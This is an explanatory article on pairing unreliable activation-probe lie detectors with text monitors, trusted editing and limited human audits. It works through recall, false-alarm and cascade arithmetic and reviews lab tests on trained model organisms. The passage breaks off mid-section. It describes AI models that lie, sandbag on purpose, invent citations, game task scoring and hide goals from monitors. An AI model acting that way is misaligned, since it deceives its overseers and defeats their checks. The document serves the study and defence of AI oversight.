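# Combining unreliable interpretability detectors with monitoring, editing and audits of AI systems

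## What intent detectors are and which safeguards they join

An intent detector is a tool that examines the internal state of an AI model for signs that the model is lying or pursuing a harmful aim. Researchers build them mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because a capable model could write text that looks harmless while working against its developers. Intent detectors take little compute to run, but they miss cases and raise false alarms, so developers use them alongside other safeguards. A second model may check what the first one writes, software may rewrite suspicious outputs before anyone uses them, and people may review some of the cases. How much safety a detector adds depends on what it measures, how often it errs and what happens after an alarm.

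### How a linear probe works

The most common intent detector is the activation probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input.

A list of numbers also marks a point in space, which is why researchers talk about "directions". The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an imaginary model with three neurons. Averaging its activations over many texts about cats gives (0.8, 0, 0.35), and the line from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction". To score a new text, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number and add up the results. Activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.86, while activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score 0.08.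 A linear probe for lying computes the same kind of weighted sum, but a training algorithm chooses the weights.

Training starts from labelled transcripts. In one common recipe, which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe, researchers take a factual statement and place it after an instruction to be honest, then place the same statement after an instruction to be dishonest. The wording of the statement is identical in the two transcripts, so a systematic difference in its activations must come from the instruction. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows this recipe, recording the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. The next step is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes as

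P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the dishonest transcripts score high and the honest ones low. On a new response, the probe scores each token and averages the scores. The developer then picks a threshold, and any response that scores above it raises an alarm.

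Researchers choose which layer to probe by trial. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared layers by cross-validation and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Training data varies widely. Of the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared, one was trained on 129,776 responses, while another was made from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the activations for the answer "yes" from those for "no".

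Running a trained probe takes very little compute, because the model already computes its activations to produce its answer. The probe adds only a weighted sum, which takes a few thousand multiplications per token, while a second model reading the same text may need billions. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors with similar accuracy. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system. Copying the activations out of the model takes some time, but *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports no measurable delay for single requests and a 0.067% delay for batches of eight, not counting the probe's own arithmetic.

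A probe saves compute only when it reads the activations of the model that wrote the text. Replaying the text through a different model to obtain activations requires a full extra pass, as *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) points out.

### Lies, deceptive intent and harmful content

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of transcripts in its training data, so it may not detect what its name suggests. It helps to distinguish statements the model believes are false, attempts to deceive someone, and content that is harmful regardless of who wrote it.

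In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They tested detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad trait. One of these models has a hidden belief that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and chooses feminine endings. But when asked directly whether the user is male or female, it answers that it has no information, which is a lie under this definition. A model that misstates last month's news because its training data is old has made an honest error.

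Intent to deceive is a narrower target. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Many falsehoods don't meet this definition. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably producing a conditioned response, without any plan for what Alice should believe. Role-play is harder to classify. When Smith and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, its reply described its own posture and gaze, as a short story would. They doubt that the model believed the situation was real. Classifying such cases requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which nobody can yet check with much confidence.

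A careful reader can usually label harmful content from the text alone. This is true of the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe to recognise, such as requests for medical or investment advice, and of the requests for help with cyberattacks that Kramár and colleagues trained theirs to recognise. But the text is not enough to label the sentence "I don't know whether you are male or female" as honest or a lie, because it can be honest from one model and a lie from another. In the strict sense, only probes for known falsehood and deceptive intent count as intent detectors, because only these depend on what the model itself knows or intends.

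Even a probe trained on lies may track something else. Von Klinski and colleagues note that many "deception" probes are, judging by their training data, lie detectors. They built a test in which the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The possible answers are "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. Most of the probes tested tended to rank false answers that followed the rule above true answers that broke it, which suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognise compliance. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) reports that monitors keep most of their performance without access to the activations that produced the behaviour, so a probe can score well without reading much information that was private to the model.

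### Misuse and misalignment

Detectors also differ in whose bad behaviour they are meant to catch. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker asks for help attacking a power grid. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving a confident answer that it knows to be wrong. Measures against the two can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning a model plausibly increase the risk that people will misuse it.

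Evidence about detecting users' intent applies only partly to detecting a model's own intent. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini examine users' prompts for signs of a planned cyberattack. Their findings on cost and engineering should also apply to probes for lying, but their accuracy figures should not, because a malicious request is visible in the prompt, while a model's hidden aim may not be visible anywhere in the text. Work on the model's own conduct is more relevant, such as Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which describes probes for detecting models that game the scoring of a task.

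### The other safeguards

Safeguards against misalignment usually divide work between untrusted and trusted models. An untrusted model is capable but might act against its developers' wishes. A trusted model is one that its developers judge unlikely to do so, and it is usually weaker.

A text monitor is a language model that reads another model's outputs, actions or chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) and scores how suspicious they are. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI has used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review the tool use and reasoning of its internal coding agents after each session and to pass suspicious cases to people.

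In trusted editing, a trusted model rewrites a suspect output before anyone uses it, to keep the useful part and remove whatever might do damage. This doesn't require proof that the output was harmful, but the rewritten version may not work as well.

In a human audit, reviewers examine selected cases and decide what to do about them. Their attention is the scarcest resource, and the audit budget is the number of cases they can examine in a given period.

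Developers often link these safeguards in a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute decides which cases a more compute-intensive one examines. In the system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigating agent, and then a human response. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

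Besides cost, a reason to pair a probe with a text monitor is that each may catch deception the other misses. The Deception Team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that a model which holds a secret goal and always denies it may leave no evidence in its outputs. Sustained deception probably requires the model to keep track internally of the truth it is hiding, and a probe might detect that. But linear probes can extract only what the model represents as a direction, and they may generalise worse than a language model that brings broad knowledge of the world to the task. The FAR.AI team treats the two methods as complementary, which depends on the assumption that they fail on different cases.

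### Error rates and rare harm

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold for flagging a case raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to score harmless cases higher than harmful ones. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that a busy system needs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe in McKenzie and colleagues'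 tests caught 43% of high-stakes cases.

The false-positive rate is also an estimate, and it is imprecise when the sample is small. If a detector flags none of 23 harmless cases, its true rate could still be about 12%, since a detector with that rate would flag none of them about one time in twenty. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore sets no threshold in a setting with 23 independent harmless cases. In another setting, with 100 such cases, a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate under 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on the test data.

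Rare harm makes even a low false-positive rate expensive. Suppose that a company runs a detector over 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and that the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 80 of the harmful transcripts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which comes to 9,999. Of the 10,079 alarms, only 80 are genuine, or about one in 126. In general, if p is the share of transcripts that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

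share of alarms that are genuine = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are genuine only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 7.4%. At the original error rates, most alarms would be genuine only if more than about one transcript in 81 were harmful.

The same numbers may look better to a reviewer. One in 10,000 of the full million transcripts is harmful, compared with one in 126 of those that raised an alarm. The detector is far too inaccurate to prove anyone guilty, but reviewers who read only the flagged transcripts find roughly eighty times as many harmful ones per hour.

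### Certifying a model or lowering the risk

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors that correspond to these two views. The "strong hope" is that a detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a particular harmful goal. A developer could then cite the detector as evidence that the model is safe. The "weak hope" is that a detector could be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it detects something only correlated with lying. They conclude from their own tests that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

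The weak hope calls for a different kind of evidence. A detector that misses half of all lies cannot certify a model, but it may still catch cases that a text monitor misses. The relevant measure is then the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every detector misses, and testing a single detector cannot measure it. Coverage, the share of a model's activity on which the safeguards are running, also matters. The question is how much such a weak detector can lower the risk as one safeguard among several when reviewers can check only a small fraction of the cases.

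## Calculations: what a weak detector adds when reviews are limited

Arithmetic can show what a second detector would add under stated assumptions, before anyone runs an experiment. In this invented example, a company has 100,000 transcripts of its model's work, 50 of them harmful, and its reviewers have time to read 1,000. A text monitor has a recall of 70%, an activation probe has a recall of 60%, and each has a false-positive rate of 1%. Their errors are independent, so a harmful transcript that the text monitor misses is no harder for the probe than any other. Real detectors may miss the same cases, and then the second one adds less. In the example, reviewers always recognise harm when they read it, and all 50 harmful transcripts do equal damage. The results are averages, so some include fractions of a transcript.

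Reading one transcript in a hundred would be a high rate by current standards. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those. OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review.

### Flagging on either alarm or on both

The simplest ways to combine two yes/no detectors are to flag a transcript when either one raises an alarm, or only when both do. Doctors who combine medical tests face the same choice, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives their names for the two rules, "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". If the detectors have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and err independently, then

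either alarm: recall = r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂, false-positive rate = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

both alarms: recall = r₁r₂, false-positive rate = f₁f₂

In the example, the text monitor misses 30% of the harmful transcripts and the probe misses 40% of those, so both miss 12%. The either-alarm rule therefore flags 44 of the 50 harmful transcripts, compared with 35 for the text monitor alone. But it also flags 1.99% of the 99,950 harmless ones, for a total of about 2,033 alarms. The both-alarm rule flags only 31 transcripts, of which 21 are harmful and 10 are false alarms, so it catches 42% of the harmful ones.

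The reviewers cannot read all 2,033 flagged transcripts. If they read 1,000 of them at random, they catch about 49% of the harm that the detectors flagged. The detectors flagged 88% of all the harm, so the reviewers catch about 43% of the total. The text monitor alone would raise about 1,034 alarms. The reviewers could read nearly all of them and would catch about 68% of the harm.

Adding the probe makes the company less safe, even though the probe is a good detector by the usual measures. About 999 of the 2,033 alarms come from the probe alone, and only nine of them are for harmful transcripts. If reviewers pick alarms at random, they spend about half their time on these probe-only alarms.

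### Which alarms to review first

The remedy is to rank the alarms before reviewing them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to choose a fixed number of AI answers for review, points out that only the order of the scores matters in this setting. Doubling every score or converting the scores into accurate probabilities would leave the same cases at the top of the list. When cases tie at the cut-off, the paper's method fills the remaining places at random.

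Two yes/no detectors sort the transcripts into four groups. The right order for reviewing them depends on each group's likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a harmful transcript falls into the group divided by the probability that a harmless one does. The ratio is (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.01), or 4,200, for transcripts that both detectors flag, and (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.99), or about 28, for those that only the text monitor flags.

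| Which detector raised an alarm | Harmful transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Likelihood ratio | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 21 | 10 | 4,200 | 68% |
| Text monitor only | 14 | 990 | 28 | 1.4% |
| Probe only | 9 | 990 | 18 | 0.9% |
| Neither | 6 | 97,961 | 0.12 | 0.006% |

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which an observation should multiply the odds that a transcript is harmful. Before any detector runs, those odds are 50 to 99,950, or about 1 to 2,000. Multiplying them by 4,200 gives odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of harm, which is the 68% in the table.

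Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that ranking cases by this likelihood ratio gives the highest possible recall for any limit on the false-positive rate. The best rule flags every case whose ratio exceeds a threshold, and flags cases exactly at the threshold with whatever probability brings the false-positive rate up to the limit.

*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a teaching note, explains the result by comparing the limit on false alarms to a budget. Flagging a group of cases catches some share of all harmful cases, but it uses up part of the budget by also flagging some share of all harmless ones. A company should start with the groups where the ratio of the first share to the second is highest, just as a buyer with limited money should start with the goods that give the most benefit per dollar. Ranking groups by the difference between the two shares can catch less harm. Suppose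 that one group holds 30% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones, while another holds 10% and 0.1%. The first group has the larger difference. But if the company can flag only 0.1% of harmless cases, it would catch 10% of the harm by flagging all of the second group and only 0.3% by flagging a hundredth of the first.

The lemma assumes a limit on false alarms, whereas an audit budget limits all reviews, including those that find harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that the two limits are nearly the same when harm is rare, because almost every alarm is then false. The ranking is correct under either limit. *Using biochemical circuits to approximately compute log-likelihood ratio for detecting persistent signals* (2019) includes a short proof that a threshold on the likelihood ratio is still optimal when true and false alarms are both penalised. The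 table shows why. If a reviewer reads a double alarm instead of a transcript that only the text monitor flagged, that review's chance of finding harm rises from 1.4% to 68%.

With this ordering, the reviewers first read the 31 transcripts that both detectors flagged and find 21 harmful ones. They spend the other 969 reviews on the about 1,004 transcripts that only the text monitor flagged, and find 13.5 more. They catch about 69% of the harmful transcripts, compared with 68% for the text monitor alone.

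That gain is only 0.7 of a transcript, while chance alone would change the number caught by about three from one batch to the next. The review budget is almost exactly enough to cover the text monitor's alarms, so reviewers read nearly the same transcripts with or without the probe. They never reach the nine harmful ones that only the probe flagged.

Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, used the lemma to find the best rule for any number of yes/no detectors. Two detectors have four possible outcomes, so there are 16 possible rules for what to flag. In the example, only five are worth considering: flag nothing, flag when both detectors alarm, flag whatever the text monitor flags, flag when either detector alarms, or flag everything. Barreno and colleagues proved that the either-alarm and both-alarm rules are always among the best rules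 when errors are independent, though with dependent errors even the order of the groups can change.

In practice, the likelihood ratios must be estimated. Barreno and colleagues do this by running the detectors on labelled cases and counting how often each outcome occurs, and they warn that some outcomes will be rare or absent. In the example, only one harmless transcript in 10,000 sets off both detectors, so a company that tested 10,000 harmless transcripts would expect to see this happen once and could easily not see it at all.

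### Using scores instead of flags

The calculation so far has been unfair to the text monitor, because it held the monitor alone to a false-positive rate of 1%, while the either-alarm rule has a rate of 1.99%. A yes/no flag records only whether a detector's score passed its threshold, and the company could lower the text monitor's threshold instead of adding a probe if it is prepared to handle about twice as many false alarms.

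How much that would achieve depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose each detector's scores are normally distributed for both harmless and harmful transcripts, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean for the harmful ones. To reach 70% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the text monitor needs a gap of 2.85 standard deviations between the two means. The probe's figures imply a gap of 2.58. These gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.98 and 0.97, so both detectors are strong.

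Under this assumption, lowering the text monitor's threshold until it flags 1.99% of harmless transcripts raises its recall to 79%. The either-alarm rule reaches 88% at the same false-positive rate, so nine percentage points of its gain come from the probe and the other nine from allowing more false alarms.

Scores can also help when combining the two detectors. A yes/no flag loses information because it treats a transcript just below the threshold like one far below it. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion* gives this loss as the reason specialists in identity checks usually prefer to combine scores. It adds that either-alarm and both-alarm rules often risk lowering overall performance when one detector is much better than the other.

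If the text monitor's errors are independent of the probe's, the company can combine their scores by multiplying their likelihood ratios. A transcript that scores two standard deviations above the harmless average on both detectors is flagged by neither, because the alarm threshold is 2.33. But a harmful transcript is about 5 times as likely as a harmless one to get that score from the text monitor, and about 6 times as likely to get it from the probe. The combined ratio is 32, higher than the 28 for the average transcript that only the text monitor flags.

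A transcript can also trigger the text monitor and still be less likely to be harmful than one drawn at random. For example, if the text monitor's score is 2.4, just over its threshold, and the probe's score is exactly the average for harmless transcripts, the combined ratio is about 0.6.

The next table compares the share of harm that reviewers catch at different audit budgets. With flags, they review cases in likelihood-ratio order, breaking ties at random, and with scores, they start with the highest.

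| Reviews | Text monitor's flags | Both detectors' flags | Text monitor's scores | Both detectors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 44% | 38% | 73% |
| 500 | 34% | 55% | 60% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 69% | 70% | 93% |
| 2,033 | 70% | 88% | 79% | 96% |

At 1,000 reviews, using the text monitor's scores alone catches slightly more harm than using both sets of flags. Using both sets of scores raises the share of harm caught to 93%. At this budget, the probe is therefore very useful if the company kept the scores and nearly worthless otherwise.

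In the row for 100 reviews, the text monitor catches 38% using its scores alone, and adding the probe raises this to 73%. That is the relevant comparison for judging the probe. Comparing only flags could mislead, because adding the probe's flags to the text monitor's raises the catch from 7% to 44%, and most of that gain comes from having any way to rank the text monitor's 1,034 alarms, which its own scores could provide.

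The figures for scores are optimistic because they depend on the bell curves holding far out in the tails, where a developer has the least data. They also depend on the scores being fine-grained. A text monitor that rates transcripts from 1 to 10 will give many of them the same rating, so its results will fall between the columns for flags and scores.

Ranking also requires the company to have the whole batch before it chooses what to review. Fraud investigators often have to choose before they have seen every transaction. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) studies inspectors who see transactions one at a time and can investigate only a fixed fraction of them. It measures success as the table does, by the share of fraud caught at each level of capacity. A company that wants to review transcripts within minutes has the same problem. It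 has to set a threshold from past traffic, so it will leave review capacity unused on quiet days and run out on busy ones.

### Cascades

In the calculations above, both detectors read every transcript. In a cascade, the text monitor reads only the transcripts that the probe passes to it, which saves most of the cost of running the monitor.

Viola and Jones made this arrangement well known in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, which describes a system for finding faces in images. Most regions of an image contain no face, so their system discards as many as possible with very simple tests and saves the harder tests for what is left. Both rates multiply from stage to stage:

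recall of the cascade = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ

false-positive rate of the cascade = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

where each stage's rates apply to the cases that reach it. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of everything else would together keep about 90% of faces and six in a million of everything else. In one experiment, a cascade of ten small classifiers was about as accurate as a single large one and nearly ten times faster.

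Misses accumulate because later stages never see the cases that an earlier stage discards, so the first stage needs a low threshold. Suppose the company lowers the probe's threshold until it flags 10% of harmless transcripts, and its recall rises to 95%. (This is somewhat generous, since recall would reach only 90% on the bell curves above.) The text monitor then catches 70% of the harmful transcripts it receives, so the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5%, of the harm. That is 3.5 percentage points less than if the text monitor read everything, but the monitor reads only about 10,000 transcripts instead of 100,000.

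The company could spend the savings on a better text monitor, paying almost ten times as much per transcript. Any monitor with a recall above 74% on the transcripts it receives would make up for the probe's misses. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a cascade that reduced the number of tokens processed by 69%, while recall fell from 81.5% to 72.8%.

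A cascade of this kind applies the both-alarm rule in sequence, so it also needs few reviews. Only about 133 transcripts pass both stages, and 33 of them are harmful. By reading them all, reviewers can catch almost as many harmful transcripts as they would by reading 1,000 of the text monitor's alarms. If they used the text monitor's scores alone to choose 133 transcripts, they would catch about 42% of all harmful transcripts.

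This may be too optimistic, since it assumes that the text monitor's false-positive rate stays at 1% on the transcripts the probe flags. Viola and Jones warn that the cases reaching later stages are harder than typical ones, so later stages raise more false alarms at a given recall.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, show that the order of two medical tests does not affect their combined accuracy if the results are independent and the rule for combining them stays the same. The order changes only the expected cost and harm of testing. When both tests must be positive, a test should come first if it is cheap and sends few people on to the next one. A probe takes so little compute that it belongs first even though it passes on a tenth of the traffic.

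A cascade can also avoid some of the accumulated misses. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system treats requests that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the rest to a language model. In their tests on cyberattack requests, the combination made fewer errors than either one alone while using the language model about 8% of the time, although the error bars were wide. They chose thresholds to suit a busy product, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

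The same design works well in the invented example. The probe raises an alarm by itself at its original threshold, where it has 60% recall, and the text monitor decides on transcripts that score between that threshold and the lower one. The probe catches 60% of the harm, and the text monitor catches 70% of the 35% that scores between the thresholds, for a total recall of 84.5%. The text monitor reads about 9% of the transcripts. However, the number of alarms rises back to about 1,132, so reviewers who read 1,000 of them at random would catch about 75% of the harm.

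### Editing instead of reviewing

Most of these results come from the limited audit budget, which matters only because alarms lead to human review. Trusted editing has no such limit, because a model can rewrite every flagged output.

Rewriting will not remove all the harm. If it leaves a share e of the harm in each output, then a rule with recall r leaves

harm left = (1 − r) + r × e

The first term is the unflagged harm, and the second is the flagged harm that survives rewriting. Suppose e is 10%. With the text monitor alone, 30% of the harm goes unflagged and 7% survives rewriting, for a total of 37%. With the either-alarm rule, 12% goes unflagged and 8.8% survives rewriting, for a total of 20.8%.

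| Edit the outputs flagged by | Harm left | Harmless outputs rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 62.2% | 10 |
| The text monitor | 37.0% | 1,000 |
| Either detector | 20.8% | 1,989 |
| No detector needed (edit everything) | 10.0% | 99,950 |

When reviewers picked alarms at random, the either-alarm rule caught much less harm than the text monitor alone. With editing, the rule leaves over 40% less harm than the text monitor alone. The detectors are the same, but the probe's extra alarms now get a response and no longer displace better alarms from the review queue.

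If reviewers check outputs in order of the likelihood ratio of their flags, 31% of the harm remains after 1,000 reviews. Editing with both detectors does better only if rewriting leaves less than about 22% of the harm in each edited output. An editor that removed half the harm from each one would leave 56% of the total.

Editing also spoils some good work, so the developer has to decide how many harmless transcripts it would accept rewriting to prevent the damage from one harmful transcript. Moving from the both-alarm rule to the text monitor's alarms adds about 79 harmless rewrites for each harmful transcript's worth of damage prevented. Moving from there to the either-alarm rule adds about 122, and moving from that to editing everything adds about 18,000. A developer who would accept 50 rewrites should edit only when both detectors raise an alarm. One who would accept 100 should edit whatever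 the text monitor flags, and one who would accept 1,000 should edit on either alarm. The detectors have the same error rates in all three cases, and the best combination rule depends on the response to an alarm.

In a medical example with real error rates, Böttcher and Felder calculate which tests to use for colorectal cancer when 2% of the people tested have it, again assuming independent errors. If treating a sick person does more than 20 times as much good as treating a healthy person does harm, the best choice is a single cheap stool test. If the ratio is between 2.33 and 20, doctors should treat only people who test positive on two different stool tests. Below 2.33, they should also require a positive colonoscopy. With each additional test required, doctors miss more cancers but treat fewer healthy people.

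*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to a fallible judge that must permit or block each action of an AI agent, and considers what happens over many actions. If the judge misses each harmful action independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of H harmful actions gets through is 1 − (1 − m)^H. For ten harmful actions, that chance is 97% with the text monitor's 30% miss rate and 72% with the either-alarm rule's 12%. If a single unblocked action is enough to cause the disaster, adding the probe helps much less than the drop in the miss rate suggests.

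A developer can respond to different alarms in different ways. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) generalises the lemma from a yes/no decision to a choice among several options, each with its own rewards and losses. In the invented example, the reviewers could still read the transcripts flagged by both detectors first and then those flagged only by the text monitor, while a trusted model rewrites every flagged output they don't reach. This leaves about 14% of the harm, compared with 30% for the same policy without the probe. Most of the difference comes from the nine harmful transcripts that only the probe flagged, which the reviewers had no time to read.

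## Laboratory tests of probes for lying and sabotage

The activation probe in the invented example had a recall of 60% at a 1% false-positive rate. At similarly strict settings, the recall of real probes has ranged from almost zero to 92%. Some of this variation comes from differences between the probes themselves, but much of it comes from how researchers defined a lie and set the alarm threshold in each test.

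### The 2025 result and its correction

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of the lies that models told when prompted to deceive, at a 1% false-positive rate. They trained the probe with a common method, placing the same factual statement after an honest and a dishonest instruction, and ignored the statement's last few tokens. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain that leaving out those tokens keeps the probe from learning to recognise true and false sentences, because a training example such as "The blue whale is the" stops before the model reaches "largest" or "smallest".

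Cooney and colleagues rebuilt this probe and found an apparent mismatch between the published method and the released code. The published method averaged the probe's scores over each harmless response, then set the threshold so that 1% of responses exceeded it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all responses and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. Correcting the calibration reduced recall on a role-playing test set from 96% to 73.2%.

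To see how such a small change can matter, suppose that 97 harmless responses have 1,000 tokens each and score low throughout, while three others have ten tokens each and score high. The high-scoring tokens make up only 30 of 97,030, so a 1% threshold based on pooled tokens falls among the low scores, and all three short responses exceed it. The false-positive rate is then 3% instead of the intended 1%. Lowering it to 1% requires a higher threshold, which also makes the probe miss more lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that even reading a different layer could change recall considerably.

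A recall of 73% would still be better than the 60% in the invented example. But it was measured on models that were following a prompt, and developers worry more about a model that acquires an aim during training and hides it.

### Checking that a model is lying

Nobody has a set of highly capable models known to hide such aims, so researchers train model organisms to stand in for them. Smith and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this training may not produce a lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, in which case it is lying. But the training may instead have changed the model's belief, or taught it to produce the words by reflex, with no internal sense that they are false. The output is the same in every case, but a probe that raises no alarm has missed a lie only if the model still believes that the sky is blue.

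Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. The best evidence came from organisms with a secret belief about the user's gender. But one of these, which its developers had trained to treat users as female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time when Cooney and colleagues gave it a set of unfamiliar tasks.

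Many organisms are built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably even without special training. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes/no questions about its goals and training, it wrongly confessed on four of them, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. On questions about four traits it did not have, it confessed between 17.5% and 20% of the time. Two newer Qwen models, made by Alibaba, did so at most 2.5% of the time. An organism built on Llama may therefore give a wrong answer about itself without lying.

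Errors in the labels can also make a good detector look bad. Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), covers both prompted and trained lies, and existing detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings. One setting uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. If a model answers correctly when a question is phrased innocently but incorrectly when it is phrased harmfully, the benchmark labels the incorrect answer a lie. If the answer key is wrong, a true answer can therefore be labelled a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key for Llama's responses, and it disagreed with the key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers, though the checking model also makes mistakes.

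Smith and colleagues also identified a circularity in attempts to improve verification. Showing that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from models whose lies they can already expose in some setting. Those lies may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues built one test for each kind of lying. For prompted lies, they asked models trivia questions under 64 instructions to be honest and 64 instructions or pressures to lie. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. To check that the model believed the correct answer, they kept only questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This produced about 5,000 test samples, which they used on 31 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 2 billion to 1 trillion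 parameters.

For trained lies, the researchers made 13 model organisms, with seven hidden behaviours between them, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One behaviour is inventing academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another is deliberately making mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. To create an organism, the researchers wrote an instruction describing the behaviour and how to deny it. They collected the model's responses under this instruction, had another model tidy them up, and then trained the original model on the tidied responses without the instruction.

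The organisms reason openly about the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Because the organisms had learned from examples of such reasoning, the researchers also tested some of them on unfamiliar tasks. The gender organisms acted on their hidden belief in 60% of these tasks when built on the older Qwen model and 78% when built on the newer one. Even a model that firmly held this belief would score below 100%, since it could complete some of the tasks without using it. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

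The study compared four detectors:

- The 2025 linear probe, with its threshold corrected.
- A "did you lie?" probe, which asks the model that question afterwards and examines its activations as it answers yes or no.
- A log-probability classifier, which asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after the suspected lie and measures how strongly the model leans towards each answer.
- A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought but not the instructions, and rates its confidence that the model is lying.

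For every detector except the judge, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of responses to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the recall and the share of honest answers that the detector leaves alone. If r is the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

balanced accuracy = ½ + (r − f) / 2

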